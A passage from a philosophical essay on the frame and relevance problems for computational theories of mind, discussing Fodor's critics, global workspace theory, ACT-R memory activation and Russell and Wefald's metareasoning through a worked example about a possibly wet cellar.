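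Ludwig and Schneider separate two problems here. The globality problem comes from steps 2 and 3. If it is genuine, computation could not explain general reasoning even with unlimited time. The relevance problem comes from steps 1 and 5 and concerns only how long the computation would take.

They answer the globality problem by distinguishing what a sentence contributes from the result of adding it. Whether adding "John loves Mary" to a text makes the total number of words odd or even depends on the text, but the sentence always contributes three words. Fodor discusses this example himself but denies that beliefs affect the simplicity of a plan in the same way.

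The cellar example supports Ludwig and Schneider. If the owner adds A4 to {A5}, she can derive WetCellar, but if she adds it to {A8}, she can derive nothing new. A4 has the same form in both cases, and the difference comes from applying modus ponens, which inspects two sentences at a time. Ludwig and Schneider grant that only further research can show whether every property that guides reasoning works like this. They have at least shown that a fact's effect can depend on its context without creating a difficulty in principle for computation, which leaves the question of how long the computation takes.

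Shanahan and Baars object that Fodor and his allies never specify which computation would take too long. Searching a large collection need not be slow. With a balanced, sorted tree, a program can find one entry among three million in about 22 comparisons. Web search engines take a fraction of a second to find the pages, among billions, that contain given words.

However, Fodor's worry is partly justified, since it is hard to test whether an axiom belongs to some minimal sufficient set. A search tree can't remove this difficulty, because membership depends on the other axioms and not on a label that could be looked up. Shanahan and Baars recognise a similar case, in which a relevant conclusion follows from several beliefs that individually show no sign of being relevant, but they set it aside as a separate issue. So a bounded reasoner cannot always judge relevance both exactly and quickly,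 which counts against the computational theory only if people can.

### How well people do it

Carruthers (2003), in *On Fodor's Problem*, argues that Fodor overestimates human thought by comparing it with science. Scientists work together, keep written records and may take years or centuries to change their minds, whereas someone thinking alone has seconds or minutes. A discovery in one science may eventually overturn a belief in another, but this is no reason to expect a person to make connections of that kind in everyday thinking. Pinker (2005), in *So How Does the Mind Work?*, makes the same objection. Samuels (2010) argues that some versions of the relevance problem arise only if we make implausible assumptions about what people can do.

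People often miss relevant facts. Cherniak's Smith held a match over a gasoline tank, and Dennett notes that people who carefully plan how to move a piano still run into obstacles they could have foreseen. He suggests that we stay out of trouble less by planning well than by remembering stories about other people's mistakes and checking our progress as we go.

In the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak gathered more systematic evidence by asking people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. One answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Some participants had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. Most of them did not apply the story to the tumour until they received a hint to use it.

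Shanahan and Baars nevertheless call human fallibility a "red herring". People do sometimes apply a fact from an unexpected domain to a new problem, and a theory has to explain how, however often they fail. That is fair, but because people do fail, the theory only needs a method of selection that is often good enough, not one that is sensitive to everything a person believes. In *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, Schneider similarly treats relevance as a serious research problem, but not as a reason to conclude that general thought is probably not computational.

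Carruthers's own explanation begins with modules, parts of the mind that can draw on only a limited store of information while they work, so each has a manageable task. He thinks language then combines their results. One module might supply "the toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another "the toy is by the blue wall". The language faculty merges these into a sentence about a long blue wall, and when the person hears it in inner speech, all the modules can work on it. This resembles partition-based theorem proving, in which conclusions pass between clusters of axioms in a shared vocabulary. It has a similar limitation. The two sentences are easy to merge only because both mention the toy and the wall, and two thoughts that matter together but share no terms would be harder to combine.

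In *Cognition in Context*, Wheeler (2008) discusses a more radical reply from the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who traced the frame problem partly to the assumption that representations guide intelligent behaviour. Perhaps the owner can walk down the cellar stairs without representing many facts about them. But axioms are representations, so this reply doesn't help her choose which ones to reason from.

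### A shared workspace

Bernard Baars's global workspace theory (1988) divides the work of selection among many specialist processes, which run unconsciously and in parallel and compete for access to a workspace of limited capacity. Information that enters the workspace becomes available to all the specialists, which can then compete to supply what comes next. According to the theory, the changing contents of the workspace are what a person is conscious of.

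Shanahan and Baars give the example of an inkblot that looks like an elephant. In the view they attribute to Fodor, a central process would have to check whether the blot was a face, then a butterfly, and so on. In a workspace architecture, a process that detects elephant-like shapes is always running and responds as soon as one appears.

We can imagine a version of the cellar example with one process for each axiom. When the question WetCellar enters the workspace, every process checks whether its axiom could help answer it. The processes for A2 and A4 respond. If A4 wins, BurstPipe enters the workspace next and the process for A5 responds, so the owner has a sufficient set after two rounds. The process for A9 also checked its axiom, but this did not delay her.

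The regress therefore arises only if a reasoner has to consider facts one at a time and at length. Even without a separate processor for each fact, a reasoner may be able to make a quick comparison with every one, as LeanPremise can.

Shanahan and Baars test their proposal on analogy, which can draw on any domain. They discuss several computer models of how people retrieve a useful comparison from memory:

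- ARCS compares the current problem with stored cases in detail. In the worst case, its running time on a serial machine grows in proportion to n²m⁴, where n is the number of cases and m is the number of statements in the largest. With a thousand times as many cases, it could take a million times as long.
- MAC/FAC, short for "many are called, few are chosen", first applies a crude test to every case and then examines the best candidates closely. With a processor for each case, the time for the matching depends on the size of the cases and not on how many there are.
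- LISA retrieves cases in parallel, but compares them with the problem one statement at a time in a small working memory. It reproduces some of the difficulties that people have with unnatural analogies.

Shanahan and Baars prefer LISA because it is the most psychologically realistic model and best fits the workspace theory. These models show that parallel retrieval can be fast. But people in Gick and Holyoak's experiments often failed to retrieve a useful analogy, so a theory has to explain those failures as well as the speed of retrieval.

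Brain imaging also gives the theory some support. In a 2001 study by Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues, words that people consciously saw activated widespread areas of the brain, while words hidden by a visual mask activated only areas that process written words. This is evidence that conscious information becomes widely available, but not that the most relevant information wins the competition. In one implementation that Shanahan and Baars describe, each process scores its own relevance, and the highest score wins. The architecture needs a good way to score relevance but does not provide one, so their claim that the frame problem is "dissolved" is too strong.

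### Memory that anticipates what is needed

A reasoner could score each fact by how useful it has been in the past. Anderson and Schooler (1991), in *Reflections of the Environment in Memory*, proposed that human memory makes information available according to how likely a person is to need it. They examined the *New York Times*, parents' speech to children and electronic mail, and found that the chance of an item coming up again depended on how often, how recently and in what pattern it had appeared. These relationships matched those that psychologists had found in human memory. *Recency and Context* adds that the odds of needing a memory also depend on how similar the present context is to those in which it was useful before.

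ACT-R, a computer model of cognition that John Anderson developed, turns this idea into a formula. Leaving out random noise, the activation of fact i is

Aᵢ = ln(Σₖ tₖ^(−d)) + Σⱼ WⱼSⱼᵢ

Here tₖ is the time since the kth use of the fact, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. The second sum covers the items j that the person has in mind. Wⱼ is the attention she gives to item j, and Sⱼᵢ is the strength of its association with the fact. Sⱼᵢ is often set to S − ln(fanⱼ), where S is a constant and fanⱼ is the number of facts associated with j. An item associated with few facts therefore gives each of them more activation, much as a rare symbol counts for more in MePo.

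Suppose the owner's question and the plumber's message have made her think of WetCellar and BurstPipe. She divides her attention equally between them, and S is 2. Each symbol occurs in two axioms, so each contributes 0.5 × (2 − ln 2), or about 0.65, to any axiom that contains it.

| Axiom | Days since each use | From past use | From context | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4: BurstPipe→WetCellar | 4, 16 | ln(0.5 + 0.25) = −0.29 | 1.31 | 1.02 |
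| A6: Rain→Umbrella | 1, 4, 16 | ln(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 0.56 | 0 | 0.56 |
| A2: FullGutter→WetCellar | 25, 100 | ln(0.2 + 0.1) = −1.20 | 0.65 | −0.55 |

The context moves A4 above the umbrella rule, which would rank first on past use alone. In ACT-R, the probability of retrieving a fact is 1/(1 + e^(−(A − τ)/s)), where A is the fact's activation, τ is a threshold, and s is the amount of noise. If τ is 0 and s is 0.5, the owner has an 88% chance of retrieving A4 and a 25% chance of retrieving A2. She is likely to think of the pipe and overlook the gutter without having compared the two rules.

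Anderson's theory also includes a stopping rule. A memory search goes through facts in order of the probability p that they are needed, and stops when pG falls below C, where G is the value of finding the needed fact and C is the effort of considering one more. If G is 20 times C, the search stops when p falls below 5%, without judging the facts further down the order.

The newspaper, speech and e-mail data support the part of the formula that deals with past use. Anderson's experiments in the 1970s are among the evidence for the part about context. People learned sentences that each placed a person in a location, and the more sentences they had learned about that person or location, the longer they took to recognise any one of them. But neither the data nor the experiments test whether people retrieve the premises that a new problem requires. The newspaper and e-mail data concern items that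 recur, and participants in the experiments only had to recognise sentences they had already learned.

A defender of Fodor can therefore reply that fast access does not explain how the right facts became associated. BurstPipe brings A4 to mind because the owner already has a rule that connects pipes with cellars. Suppose workmen have dug a trench in her street that now drains towards her house. She knows about the trench but has never connected road works with her cellar, so neither past use nor the present context would bring the trench to mind. If she thinks of it anyway, the formula does not explain why.

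General knowledge could provide a link. The owner might ask where water collects, think of holes in the ground and so remember the trench. This takes several retrievals, and at each one the useful thought competes with others about rivers, drains or the bath. The formula explains how she finds familiar connections quickly, and it correctly predicts that she will often miss unfamiliar ones. Nobody can fully explain how people find the unfamiliar ones they do find. This gap in the theory doesn't show that the process is not computational.

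### Deciding how long to think

Stopping when pG falls below C requires estimates of p, G and C, and the owner could spend time improving those estimates. She would then have to decide how long to spend on that, and so on without end. Elga and Rayo avoided this regress by judging thinkers only from outside. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, in their book *Do the Right Thing* (1991), developed a theory that a program can partly apply to itself. They treat a computation as an action that has value because it may change what the reasoner does next. The value of a computation is:

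- the expected utility of the action she will choose after the computation
- minus the expected utility of the action she would choose now
- minus the cost of the time the computation takes

Suppose the owner thinks there is a 30% chance that her cellar is wet. If it is and she leaves her boxes there, she will lose £100. Moving them would take effort that she values at £40. Her expected loss from leaving them is £30, so without further thought she would leave them.

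She could first think about the pipe, which would take £2 worth of her time. She sees a 20% chance that this will prove the cellar wet, in which case she would move the boxes. Otherwise the chance of a wet cellar falls to 12.5%, and she would leave them, with an expected loss of £12.50. Her expected loss after thinking is therefore 0.2 × £40 + 0.8 × £12.50, or £18. Thinking lowers her expected loss by £12 and costs £2, so its value is £10. Thinking about the market for the same time would not change what she did with the boxes, so its value would be −£2.

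To calculate a step's value exactly, she would have to consider all the thinking she might do after it, which is usually too much to work out. Russell and Wefald therefore estimate the value of each step as if the reasoner would act immediately after it. This can go wrong when several steps are useful only together. Suppose recalling each of A1, A2 and A3 costs £1, and recalling all three would also have a 20% chance of proving that the cellar is wet. Together, the three steps are worth £12 − £3, or £9. But recalling A2 alone would not change her decision, so its estimated value is −£1, and she would never begin. She could evaluate the three steps as a group, but only if she already knew which axioms belong together.

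The approximation can still be useful, even though Russell and Wefald acknowledged that the assumption behind it is false in general. In 1989 they reported that an Othello program using it soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions. Both programs evaluated positions in the same way, so the advantage came from better choices about which moves to analyze.

Even a rough estimate takes time, so at some level the reasoner has to follow a policy without first calculating whether it is worth following. She can use a fixed policy, such as "recall three facts and then act", or learn one from earlier questions. Either policy will sometimes make her stop too early or too late.

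That doesn't make the policy unreasonable, because calculating the best choice has a cost too. Suppose that one in five thoughts about household problems saves the owner £12, the rest save nothing, and each costs £1. If she always has the thought, she gains an average of £1.40 (0.2 × £12 − £1). If she first spends £3 working out whether the thought will help, and has it only when it will, she avoids useless thoughts but loses an average of £0.80 (0.2 × £11 − £3).

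Russell later used the term "bounded optimality" for a standard that takes this into account. By this standard, the best program is the one that does best overall on a given machine, even if some of its individual choices are not the best possible. A designer can compare policies in advance, or a reasoner can learn from experience between questions. Pudlák's short time limit for each attempt is a fixed policy of this kind, and it worked well. But as Millgram's criticism of Harman suggests, whoever uses such a policy needs some evidence that it has worked on similar questions.

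A policy that has worked before may fail when circumstances change. Dennett raises this objection to programs that rely on stereotyped situations, which do well until something unusual happens and then behave as rigidly as insects. People can think more carefully when they are surprised, and the owner could likewise stop after three facts unless something contradicts her expectations. But as Dennett points out, a reasoner can be surprised only if it expected something else. A dry floor will make the owner reconsider her cellar only if she has already used A4 and A5, or the rules about rain, to conclude that it is wet.
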